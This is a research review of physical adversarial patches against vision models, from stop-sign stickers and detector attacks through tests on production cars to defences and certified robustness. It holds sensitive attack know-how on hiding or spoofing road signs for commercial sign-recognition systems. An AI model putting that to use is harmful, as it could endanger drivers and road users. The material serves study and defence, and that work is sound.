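A car's camera records a whole street, so software has to find the sign before labelling it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the team's own photographs and videos: YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes that may contain objects and then labels each box. Both detected every altered stop sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts because they considered the effect too obvious to need a significance test.

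They attributed the difference to the cropping. A sign looks an eighth as wide from 40 feet as it does from 5 feet, but it fills the same 32 pixels after a tight crop and a resize. Stretching the crop to a square also undoes much of the narrowing of a sign seen from an angle. If the crops were tight, the classifiers' inputs varied much less than the listed distances and angles suggest, although resizing did not restore the lost detail.

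Detectors rarely place a box so exactly. A box is commonly counted as correct if its overlap with the true one is at least half of the area the two cover together, so a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of the sign's width and still count. A pattern that fools a detector must therefore work at many positions within the box. The detector may also use the sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes, and it often works with more pixels than the 32 × 32 of the two classifiers.

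Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical object that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune. They also considered an attack on a sign classifier to be of no particular interest, since no application needs to classify closely cropped signs. In the conference version, Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to attack classifiers.

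That reply fairly describes the study, which contains no claim to have fooled a detector. It does not justify the inference that many readers drew about self-driving cars. However, Lu and colleagues go too far in dismissing classifiers, because a system could use one program to find signs and another to identify them. The second program would receive crops similar to the study's but less exact, and the results with pseudo-random crops suggest that the stickers would still often fool it.

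### Attacks designed for detectors

Two months later, three of the four critics fooled a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used videos of real approaches to a stop sign to compute patterns covering the whole sign, then printed the patterns and drove past them. The two milder patterns, which had worked well on stored video, only occasionally fooled Faster R-CNN on the road. The most extreme pattern worked better, with Faster R-CNN detecting that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller ordinary stop sign nearby. When they confined the changes to part of the sign, the attack worked only occasionally even on stored video, and similar attacks on faces failed completely.

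In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) announced success with stickers in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. They reported that YOLO detected their new stickered sign only when the camera was close, but they gave neither the full method nor success rates. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) criticised the note for withholding its method. They also said the critics' pattern was hard even for a person to see against its background.

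Chen and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) in a targeted attack on the object detector Faster R-CNN. Because the detector may propose several boxes for one stop sign, their search averages the loss over all of them. They changed only the red area, which is most of the sign's surface, and left the white letters intact so that people could still recognise the sign. In indoor photographs from 5 to 40 feet, the detector's most confident label for the printed sign was "person" 87% of the time.

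Stickers got a full test in July 2018, when Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, published their revised method. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. To make a sign disappear, the attacker has to keep the probability of "stop sign" low in every one, so the new loss is the highest such probability among all the boxes:

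$$J_d = \max_{s,\,b} P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

Here $s$ is a cell and $b$ is one of its boxes. The first attempts failed once the sign moved elsewhere in the picture, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted. The team therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the search. They also replaced the norm penalty with total variation, because the norm penalty produced blocky patterns that worked less well from a distance.

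They tested a full poster and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming from 30 feet away and moving closer until the sign left the picture. They designed both attacks using only YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attacks transfer to another detector. Each figure is the share of video frames, out of 209 to 249, in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Attack and setting | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
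|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

These rates are less carefully defined than those of the first study. They count every frame without a detection, and the paper gives no rate for a clean sign filmed in the same way. Detectors sometimes miss ordinary signs, as the critics' footage shows, so some of these frames may have had no detection even without the attack. A clean sign should usually be easy to detect at 30 feet or less, which makes the high rates convincing, but the 18.9% is much harder to interpret.

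The stickers were especially ineffective when part of the sign was outside the picture, perhaps because one of the two stickers was then missing. In poor light, from far away or at sharp angles, the camera didn't capture the pattern's details and the attack failed, although the sign's shape, colour and lettering were still visible.

The exchange established that the 2017 stickers fooled classifiers given cropped signs but did not fool standard detectors. It also showed that detectors have no general protection against printed patterns, since attacks that included changes of position in the search worked on two of them. Lu and colleagues were right that detectors are harder to fool and that success against a classifier is poor evidence of success against a detector. They also doubted that printed patterns could fool detectors at all, and this was disproved the following year.

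Neither side had tested a car's complete system. Eykholt and colleagues point out that such a system would normally base its decisions on most of the frames it receives, so a few correct detections might not prevent a wrong decision. By the same reasoning, an attack that hides the sign in 18.9% of frames would probably have no effect. Only tests on real cars could show whether even the stronger attacks could affect a vehicle's behaviour.

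## Tests on production cars and the measurement of physical success

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and show the result on the dashboard, and some also use the reading to warn the driver or control the speed. Researchers who attack such a system usually have no access to its software and can observe only its output. Since 2019, they have driven several cars past adversarial signs. Some signs fooled a car on almost every pass, but an attack that works on one car model often fails on another.

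### From one misread frame to a wrong action

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second and has a sign in view for five seconds records it 150 times. One misread picture rarely matters, because a typical system does several things before the car reacts:

1. It detects the sign, by finding a part of the picture that looks like one.
2. It crops that part and resizes it. The crop shifts a little from frame to frame.
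3. It classifies the crop. (An object detector does all the work up to this point in one network.)
4. It tracks the sign over time, and may wait until several frames agree.
5. It remembers the reading, so that the car can still act on it when the sign is out of view.
6. It displays the sign, warns the driver or changes the speed. A more automated car may first compare the reading with a map or with other sensors.

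Carmakers use different designs and publish little about them. The road-sign tests in the last section scored each frame separately, so they did not include tracking or memory. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to act on the majority result across frames. If it does, an attack that hides a stop sign in 85% of frames succeeds. But if the car stores every sign it detects, detecting the stop sign in the other 15% could be enough to make it stop.

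### Altered speed-limit signs on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, claimed the first physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Their mask covered the whole speed-limit sign rather than a patch on it, so the attack could alter any part of the sign's face but nothing around it. The change still occupies a limited area of the camera's picture, but the attacker has to replace the entire sign on the road. The search penalised large changes and restricted all changes to shades of grey, so that people might take them for wear or sun damage.

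The researchers had no access to the car's software, so they computed the signs on their own classifiers and relied on the attacks transferring to the car. They expected fewer than 5% to work. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they first showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and at up to 45 degrees to the side, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. They kept the roughly 100 signs that this classifier misclassified in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean version correctly, then chose by hand which of these to print.

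They then put altered and clean signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in different positions in the lane and over several hours of daylight. They recorded the sign system's output from the car's internal data network. It reacted to altered signs in four ways:

| Reaction of the car's sign system | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Reported the true speed limit | Failure |
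| Reported the attacker's speed limit | Success |
| Reported nothing | Failure |
| Froze for about a minute | Success |

About 40% of the printed signs succeeded, and those that did produced the same reaction on almost every lap. This consistency is the strongest part of the result, because the car's reading of the sign had already passed through whatever tracking and memory the car used.

The 40% is a share of carefully selected signs, so it is weak evidence of how often an unselected sign would work. Selecting signs is still a fair way to test a threat, since an attacker can do the same. The figure also comes from one car and combines freezes with misreadings, which are quite different errors. Counting "nothing" as a failed attack makes sense only if the attacker wants a false speed on the display, because an attacker who wants the sign to go unread would have succeeded. The test measured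 what the system reported and did not show that the car drove at the wrong speed.

Tencent's Keen Security Lab examined a Tesla in the same year. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the lab triggered the automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road could create a false lane, but it had not demonstrated this in real driving.

### Three published attacks on four car models

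In 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues reported the first large-scale measurement in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. They estimate that their set-up represents at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. To protect the manufacturers, they published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested. They point out that earlier work on commercial systems had covered only one car model at a time, sometimes an unidentified one.

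Wang's team tested hiding attacks, which try to stop the car from noticing a real sign. They chose three that had already worked in physical tests against models the attackers could not inspect: the 2018 attack on object detectors by Eykholt and colleagues, and attacks by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). They computed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They tested outdoors on sunny afternoons, in measured and nearly constant light, and counted an attempt as successful if the car failed to display the sign.

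The attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars. Those cars were more vulnerable than the academic models that researchers usually attack. But the success did not extend to the other car models or sign types, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported on academic models. Jia and colleagues had reported success against a commercial system, but the wider test suggests that their result depended on the car they used.

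So a production car can be an easy target. An attacker who knows which car model will pass, and can practise on one, might reliably hide a sign from it. These attacks are much less likely to work for someone who alters a sign on a public road without knowing which cars will pass. All the patterns were computed on models other than the carmakers' own, so the study does not measure what an attacker with a carmaker's software could do. Wang and colleagues told the companies about their results.

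### Signs remembered by their place

Part of the gap between cars and academic models may come from a design that Wang and colleagues call "spatial memorization", which they did not expect and found to be common in commercial systems. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished responding to it, for example by driving past the place where the sign stood. When they showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, the system still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later.

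The car's memory of detected signs makes hiding attacks harder and makes appearing attacks, which try to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, easier. Suppose that as the car approaches, an attack fails in the first half of the frames and works in the second half, for an average success rate of 50%. If the attack was meant to hide a real sign, it failed completely, because the car memorised the sign during the first half. If it was meant to make a false sign appear, it succeeded, because the car memorised the false sign during the second half.

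The difference grows with the number of chances that the system has to memorise something. Let $d$ be the distance over which the camera can read the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the time the system needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains about

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

stretches of road, each long enough for memorising. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the attack works in each stretch with the same probability $p$ and that the stretches are independent. A hiding attack has to work in all of them, and an appearing attack in at least one:

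$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

If the camera can read the sign from 50 metres, the car travels at 10 metres per second and memorising takes one second, the approach divides into five stretches of 10 metres each.

| Success in each stretch | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | over 99.9% |
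| 98% | 90.4% | over 99.9% |

To succeed on nine out of ten approaches, the hiding attack must work about 98% of the time in each stretch, but the appearing attack only about 37%. In the row for 50%, the two differ by 93.75 percentage points, almost the same as the gap of at least 93.8 points that Wang and colleagues report for some cases in their own analysis.

The gap narrows at higher speeds. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h) the same approach has only two stretches, so with $p$ at 50% the hiding attack succeeds 25% of the time and the appearing attack 75%. The gap also narrows if the stretches are not independent. A patch that works in every stretch on some days and in none on others would have the same success rate for both goals. But for a given pattern of successes, hiding is never easier than appearing, because an attack that works in every stretch also works in at least one.

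A hiding attack may survive failing in a few frames if the system must see an object for longer than that before memorising it. Fifteen failures scattered among 100 frames might do no harm, while fifteen in a row could ruin the attack, yet an average over frames gives both cases the same score. The distance at which the attack fails also matters. A car that first reads a stop sign from 5 feet away, where the 2017 stickers failed, gains little by remembering it.

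Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into new success measures. They divide the approach into segments, take the attack's success in each, and calculate whether the system would end up with a sign in memory. When they applied the measures to earlier research, the picture changed considerably:

- White-box attacks that had scored about 56% by the usual measure fell to about 7%.
- Hiding attacks transferred to an unknown model reached only about 13%.
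- Some changes to an attack's design that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about one.
- For hiding and appearing attacks from the same paper, the usual measure could rank the harder goal as the easier one.

These rates are calculated, not observed on a dashboard, and they depend on how accurately the model describes a car's memory. But the direction of the correction is hard to dispute. A frame average of 50% might correspond to anything from complete failure to complete success.

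Attacks that replace one reading with another, like the altered speed limits in the Negev, combine parts of both goals. The false reading has to enter the car's memory, and the true one has to stay out or be overridden. The carmaker decides which of two conflicting readings takes priority.

If false signs are easier to create than real ones are to hide, they deserve more study than they have had. Two of the researchers from the car tests also worked on *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies this kind of attack using patterns that look harmless to people but that sign-recognition models classify as real signs.

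### Selected clips and averages over frames

Memory is a problem specific to systems that act over time, but success rates for physical patches can mislead even when a system handles each picture separately, because they depend on where the camera was and which pictures the researchers chose.

A patch that works only from more than 10 metres away would succeed in 80% of frames if a car approached it from 50 metres at a constant speed. If the driver instead took four seconds over the first 40 metres, then braked and took another four over the last 10, the same patch would succeed in 50% of frames.

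Selected examples are worse because they leave out the failures. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write that their patches consistently achieve high success rates in the physical world. Their evidence is a set of photographs in which detectors miss objects that carry a printed patch, with no count of attempts or failures. They measured the digital version properly, on three detectors and with plain grey, white and random-noise patches as controls. Papers in this field often measure digital attacks more carefully than physical ones, because adding a patch to thousands of stored images is quick, while every physical trial takes somebody's time.

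### Cardboard people and a screen

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, complain that most physical evaluations are either qualitative or report a rate over video frames that does not allow a fair comparison between patches. People change their pose between recordings, the light shifts, and a new print never hangs in quite the same place. Their remedy is a laboratory set-up for person detectors, which could be adapted to other tasks:

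1. Stand a life-size cardboard cut-out of a person in a room with controlled lighting, and put a flat screen where the person would wear the patch.
2. Show each patch on the screen in turn, without moving anything. Include a black screen and random noise as controls.
3. Record video, run the detector on a number of frames, and average its highest detection score in each frame.
4. Repeat at distances from 2 to 9 metres, from up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above and below, with six different cut-outs.

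They used this to test a new kind of patch. A more distant camera blends neighbouring pixels, so they grouped the patch's pixels into blocks of a single colour and used the search to adjust the blocks' boundaries and colours. On stored images, the two best versions lowered average precision from 100% to 22.23% and 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for a well-known earlier patch and 92.23% for random noise. The ranking was mostly the same in the laboratory, where these two versions also beat the earlier patch at most distances and angles.

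The measurements were erratic, however. All the patches tended to become less effective with distance, but some had sudden peaks in effectiveness at particular distances, and a few still worked from extreme angles. The detector's confidence in the cut-outs also fell as the camera moved back, even when the screen was blank. Without the blank-screen control, a researcher would have attributed some of that drop to the patch. When real people carried the patches and moved about, the patches failed to hide them in most positions.

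Bagley and colleagues also tried the patches on detectors that had not been used to compute them. Some of the transfer was strong on stored images, but they found the physical results "not good enough to be reported". It is good that they mention this, but a table of the weak results would have been useful, since an attacker on the street would usually face a detector that had not been used to compute the patch.

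The protocol gives up some realism for control, since a screen avoids printing errors and a cardboard figure does not move as a person does. The average score also does not measure how often the attack succeeds. If a detector reports a person whenever the score exceeds 0.5, a patch that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 has a large measured effect, but the detector still reports the person. The numbers apply only to person detectors, but tests on classifiers can use the same method of fixing the scene, changing one condition at a time, and including a blank patch and a random patch at every position.

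### Photographing a patch and rebuilding the scene

A laboratory can repeat the same test exactly, but it doesn't reproduce the conditions of a real street. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photograph a real scene from many sides and build a three-dimensional computer model of it from small translucent blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. They attach the patch to an object in the model and produce pictures from any camera position. They then map the positions from which the patch works, which they call its operational envelope.

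They checked the method with printed patches on seven objects, three of them road signs and the rest ordinary things such as a laptop and a binder. There were about 305 photographs of each object on average. They attacked an image classifier, a vision transformer to which they had full access, and counted an attempt as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. For each photograph, they made a matching picture from the computer model. They also tried the simpler and more usual method, a flat overlay, which stretches a copy of the patch to fit the view and pastes it onto a clean picture. The table gives the success rates.

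| Distance | Angle from straight ahead | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
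| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The third row is the most striking: the printed patch almost never worked when seen from close up and far to the side, but the overlay predicted success in about 60% of cases. Yuan and Zhang explain that the overlay keeps too much of the patch's frontal appearance. Many digital tests of "physical" robustness paste patches in roughly this way, so their results at steep angles deserve some suspicion. However, between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patch did best of all at more than 45 degrees, perhaps because the photographs in different rows showed different objects.

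Yuan and Zhang summarise the comparison as 99.30% consistency for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlay. Those figures compare only the averages in the bottom row, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Across the eight conditions, weighted equally, the average absolute error is about 6 percentage points for AdvScene and about 19 for the overlay. AdvScene is still clearly better, but it is far from 99% accurate, and beyond 3 metres it makes the attack look much stronger than it was. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the problem at long range and restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances, although road signs matter most at longer ones.

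After checking the method, the researchers simulated patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects, producing 2,457 views of each, and tested three classifiers and two detectors. Targeted attacks on classifiers succeeded most often near the view used to compute the patch, and their success rate fell sharply as the camera moved away from it. Tilting the camera sideways made less difference, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the picture. Untargeted attacks worked over a wider range of views. Larger patches were more effective but still failed from far away or from the side.

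Yuan and Zhang also changed the search that produces the patch, again attacking classifiers. Without expectation over transformation, the patch had almost no effect away from its original view. Most of the method's benefit came from varying geometry, such as rotation, scale and perspective. Varying only blur, noise or camera quality gave almost no benefit. A penalty on the patch's $L_2$ norm hardly reduced its range, which suggests that a physical patch could be somewhat fainter than attackers usually make it.

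The penalty for unprintable colours made no consistent difference either, but this test could hardly have shown one. The computer model displays the patch in the colours of the digital file, so using a colour that no printer can produce does not weaken the attack. In the eyeglass experiments, which used printed frames, unprintable colours were associated with failure.

Yuan and Zhang also used 28 scenes containing traffic signs, recorded by Waymo's cars, and tested only attacks that hide the signs from detectors. The effect faded faster than with everyday objects. Moving the camera one way could weaken the attack more than moving it the other way, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, were also vulnerable at different positions. Geometry should also affect classifiers in cars, because they receive the same small, slanted image of the sign,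 but the success rates should not carry over because hiding a sign and changing its label are different tasks. Yuan and Zhang did not simulate weather or motion blur, and they tested no complete driving system.

### Use outside research

No later study seems to have repeated the 2025 measurement on a comparable range of production cars. There also seems to be no well-documented case of anyone outside research using a computed patch to fool a car's sign reader or another deployed classifier. Researchers who test these attacks justify their work by possible rather than past accidents.

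The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard will probably blame the car, and an investigator would examine the sign only if they already suspected it. Still, the lack of cases fits the test results, in which attacks worked reliably on some cars and poorly on others. It also fits the objection by Gilmer and colleagues that anyone who wants to stop a car from detecting a sign can knock it down.

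## Defences against patches by training, filtering and proof

Researchers have spent years making classifiers robust to faint changes to the whole image. If that robustness also held against patches, no separate defence would be needed. The formal comparison of the two attackers gives little reason to expect this, since each can produce images that the other cannot. But real networks might still do better than the worst case, so researchers had to test them.

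### Training against faint changes helps little

Wu and colleagues tested the two leading methods. The first, adversarial training, replaces the ordinary training loss with the loss on attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. Wu and colleagues trained networks with perturbation bounds from 4/255 to 32/255, reaching the larger bounds in stages.

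The second method, randomised smoothing, adds noise to 1,000 copies of a picture, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If a perturbation is small compared with the noise, the original and the attacked picture produce nearly the same mixture of noisy copies, so the most common label rarely changes. A strong patch is large compared with the noise, so this argument does not apply to it.

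The experiments simulated three attacks from earlier sections: eyeglass frames on the faces of ten people, stickers on 40 stop signs, and universal patches on both faces and signs. Against the frames, the most robust L-infinity network was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks, and it recognised fewer than 70% of unattacked faces, compared with 98.94% for the ordinary network. With randomised smoothing, accuracy fell below 20% even against fairly weak attacks and often to nearly zero against strong ones.

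The table gives accuracy under the other two attacks. The last row is a new method, explained below.

| Training | Stop signs, stickers | Faces, 5% patch | Faces, 10% patch | Faces, 20% patch | Traffic signs, 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 9.76% | 58.62% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 42.5% | 57.38% | 53.58% | 28.85% | 70.21% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.5% | 81.05% | 58.83% | 26.55% | 68.17% |
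| Adversarial rectangles | 90.5% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 81.24% | 88.41% |

For faces, these figures are for the strongest versions of the two older methods in the paper's appendix. The paper's summary is supposed to use the best settings but lists weaker results, such as 36.26% instead of 58.83% for smoothing against the 10% patch. Using the stronger results narrows the gap but doesn't change the ranking.

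Some robustness from L-infinity training therefore carries over to patches, but not much, and the training can even make a network more vulnerable. Against the 5% patch, it left the face network 23 percentage points worse than no defence. The training did work against L-infinity attacks. When PGD changed every value by up to 8/255, a traffic-sign network trained up to a bound of 16/255 still classified 86.76% of signs correctly, compared with 24.65% for the ordinary network. Wu and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to resist the wrong attack.

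### Training on adversarial rectangles

Their remedy was to keep adversarial training and change the attack inside it. For each training picture:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the picture and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position.
3. Adjust the network's weights to classify the result correctly.

Computing the rectangle's content separately for every position would find stronger attacks but take too long to repeat throughout training. A faster version of the search tries a grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 positions where the loss gradient is largest. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face or 5% of a traffic sign.

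Rectangle training gives much better results than either older method, even though the network never trained on the shapes used in the tests. The stop-sign attack uses several small stickers, and eyeglass frames look nothing like a solid rectangle, but in the paper's graphs rectangle training also does much better than the older methods against the frames. The position and content of the training patches seem to matter more than their exact shape.

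The protection weakens once the patch is much larger than the training rectangle. On faces, accuracy fell from 97.18% with a patch covering 15% of the image to 24.19% with one covering 25%. Training on squares of about the same area as the rectangles gave higher accuracy at 25% (44.14%) but lower accuracy at 20% (63.23%). The method also lowered accuracy on unattacked traffic signs, from 98.69% to 92.51% for the version that reached 90.5% against stickers, but did not lower it on unattacked faces.

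These figures are for particular attacks. The face patches were universal, computed on 27 photographs, and a patch computed for one face should be stronger. The test set of forty stop signs is also small. Rectangle training is still the most convincing defence of its kind here, because the attacker's gradient passes through the defended network itself and there is no separate filter to bypass.

### Dimming the parts that change abruptly

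A filter leaves the network alone and cleans each picture before the network classifies it. Naseer and colleagues noticed that computed patches are full of sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and built a filter called local gradients smoothing around this. The gradient here is the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which has nothing to do with the loss gradient that an attacker uses. The filter works as follows:

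1. Measure how steeply the picture changes at each pixel, and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. Call the result $g(x)$.
2. Divide the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and set $g$ to zero in every block where its average is 0.1 or less.
3. Dim the remaining pixels by computing $x \odot (1-\lambda g(x))$, with $\lambda = 2.3$ in the strongest version.

A pixel with a value of 0.9 and a steepness of 0.3 becomes 0.9 × (1 − 0.69), or about 0.28. Any pixel with a steepness above 0.43 becomes black. Step 2 protects smooth areas, where a single edge would otherwise lose detail needlessly.

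The table compares this filter with others on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The attack is the 42 × 42 pixel version of LaVAN described earlier.

| Filter | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 71.05% | 70.90% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77% | 67.70% |
| Median filter | 70.59% | 63.90% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% |

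Smoothing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. It also restored the correct label on 90.5% of 1,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled "toaster" because of a 95 × 95 pixel patch.

Digital watermarking, an earlier filter by Jamie Hayes, works better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. It covers the area with the largest loss gradients, which is often the patch in an attacked picture but usually the object itself in a clean one.

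### An attacker who takes the filter into account

In those tests, the attacker computed the patch for the network alone, and the defender then added a filter. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the search for a patch. Naseer and colleagues tried one such attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), on 1,000 photographs. BPDA runs the filter when computing the network's output but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The attack succeeded 18% of the time against their filter and 88% without it, and they concluded that the filter was highly resistant.

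Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, overturned that conclusion with a simpler attack. The dimming in step 3 is ordinary multiplication, so they computed the gradient directly through it. They used BPDA only against digital watermarking. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Filter and attack | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
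| Local gradients smoothing, attack ignores it | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradients smoothing, attack includes it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking, attack ignores it | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking, attack includes it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attack broke both filters even though it could place patches only in the corners of the picture. With the true gradient, the attacker can account for which contrasts the filter will dim and search for a patch that still works after filtering. BPDA does not account for this dimming because it assumes that the filtered picture resembles the original, which is far from true when the filter has nearly blacked out the patch. The attack worked although the choice of blocks in step 2 has no useful gradient.

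Part of the gap between the 18% and the drop to 14% accuracy may come from scoring, since Naseer and colleagues aimed for one chosen label while Chiang and colleagues counted any error. Scoring can hardly explain the fall from 71% to 3% for the largest patch, because both figures use the same measure.

### A current filter: Concept-Based Masking

Mehrotra and colleagues look for the patch in the network's internal activity instead of in the pixels. Their filter uses CRAFT, a tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, which breaks this activity for a class into a few recurring patterns called concepts. For dogs, these might correspond to ears or fur. CRAFT scores each concept by how much varying it changes the prediction. For a new picture, the filter takes the two highest-scoring concepts for the predicted label and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. If a patch determines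 the label, it should activate at least one of these concepts.

The filter is appealing because the defender doesn't have to guess the size of the patch. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, it restored the correct label on 94.4%, 96.0% and 95.9% of successfully attacked pictures, for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the picture. Accuracy on clean pictures was 97.9%. With blurring set to 1% of pixels instead of 5%, recovery from the largest patch dropped to 52.1%. The table comparing settings lists the reported one with the same scores as the final result, so Mehrotra and colleagues seem to have chosen it on the pictures they used for that result.

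Mehrotra and colleagues did not test their filter against an adaptive attack. They list this as a limitation and acknowledge that an attacker could design a patch to manipulate the concepts themselves. Local gradients smoothing seemed almost as effective until someone attacked it by computing gradients through it. Until someone tries a similar attack on this filter, the 96% figure only measures protection against attackers who don't know about the filter.

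### Why a limit on area permits a proof

Testing a defence against one attack never rules out a better attack. Chiang and colleagues cite a case in which a new search method found 47% more adversarial examples than gradient-based search. A proof of robustness covers every attack in the threat model, including those nobody has invented yet.

Patch attacks are unusually well suited to proofs of robustness because the attacker leaves most of the image untouched. A calculation that uses only pixels outside the patch gives the same result as it would without the attack. An L-p attacker changes every pixel a little, so no part of the image is certain to be clean. The defender still doesn't know where the patch is, and the methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

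The first certified defence against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, calculates the range of values that each unit in the network could take. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, while each pixel outside keeps its known value. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds 0.5 times a pixel inside the patch and subtracts 0.2 times an outside pixel whose value is 0.4. Its output must lie between −0.08 and 0.42. The method carries these ranges through all the layers and repeats the calculation for every patch position. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label at every position, no patch of that size can change the answer.

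The ranges are wider than necessary because the method assumes that every unit could reach its extreme at once, which no single patch could cause. The ranges are narrow enough to prove anything only in specially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with a 5 × 5 pixel patch (2.4% of the picture), the best network had a certified accuracy of 30.3%. Its clean accuracy was 47.8%, while the same design reaches about 89% with normal training. Chiang and colleagues considered the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

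### Voting by vertical strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, presented a method that scales and whose proof needs only counting. They use a network to classify the image from one vertical strip, with the rest hidden. They repeat this for a strip starting at every column, with strips at the right edge wrapping round to the left, and output the label with the most votes.

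Take a picture 224 pixels wide, strips 19 pixels wide and a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. There are 224 strips. If the patch occupies columns 101 to 132, the first strip to touch it starts at column 83 and the last at column 132, which makes 50. In general, a patch $m$ pixels wide touches at most

$$m+s-1$$

strips of width $s$. The other 174 strips contain none of the attacker's pixels, so their votes cannot change.

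At worst, the attacker takes 50 votes from the leading label and gives them all to the runner-up. This cuts the lead by 100, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. Suppose "dog" has 170 votes and "cat" has 40. The worst attack leaves "dog" ahead by 120 to 90. If "dog" is the correct label, the picture counts towards certified accuracy. If the votes were 140 to 50 instead, the attacker could make them 90 to 100, so there would be no certificate.

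The proof does not depend on how the network classifies a strip or how the attacker computes the patch. Levine and Feizi also let the network cast votes for several labels on a strip, or for none if the strip contains nothing useful. The proof still holds because each strip adds at most one vote to any label.

Whole strips work much better against patches than the randomly chosen pixels that an earlier method by the same two researchers used to classify each picture. Scattered pixels are more likely to include part of a patch than adjacent ones. In their example of a 3 × 3 patch in an 8 × 8 picture, four random pixels include part of the patch 46.3% of the time, but a 2 × 2 block overlaps it only 25% of the time. There are also few enough strips to try them all. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, so a defender using the earlier method could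 only sample them and give a guarantee that held with a certain probability.

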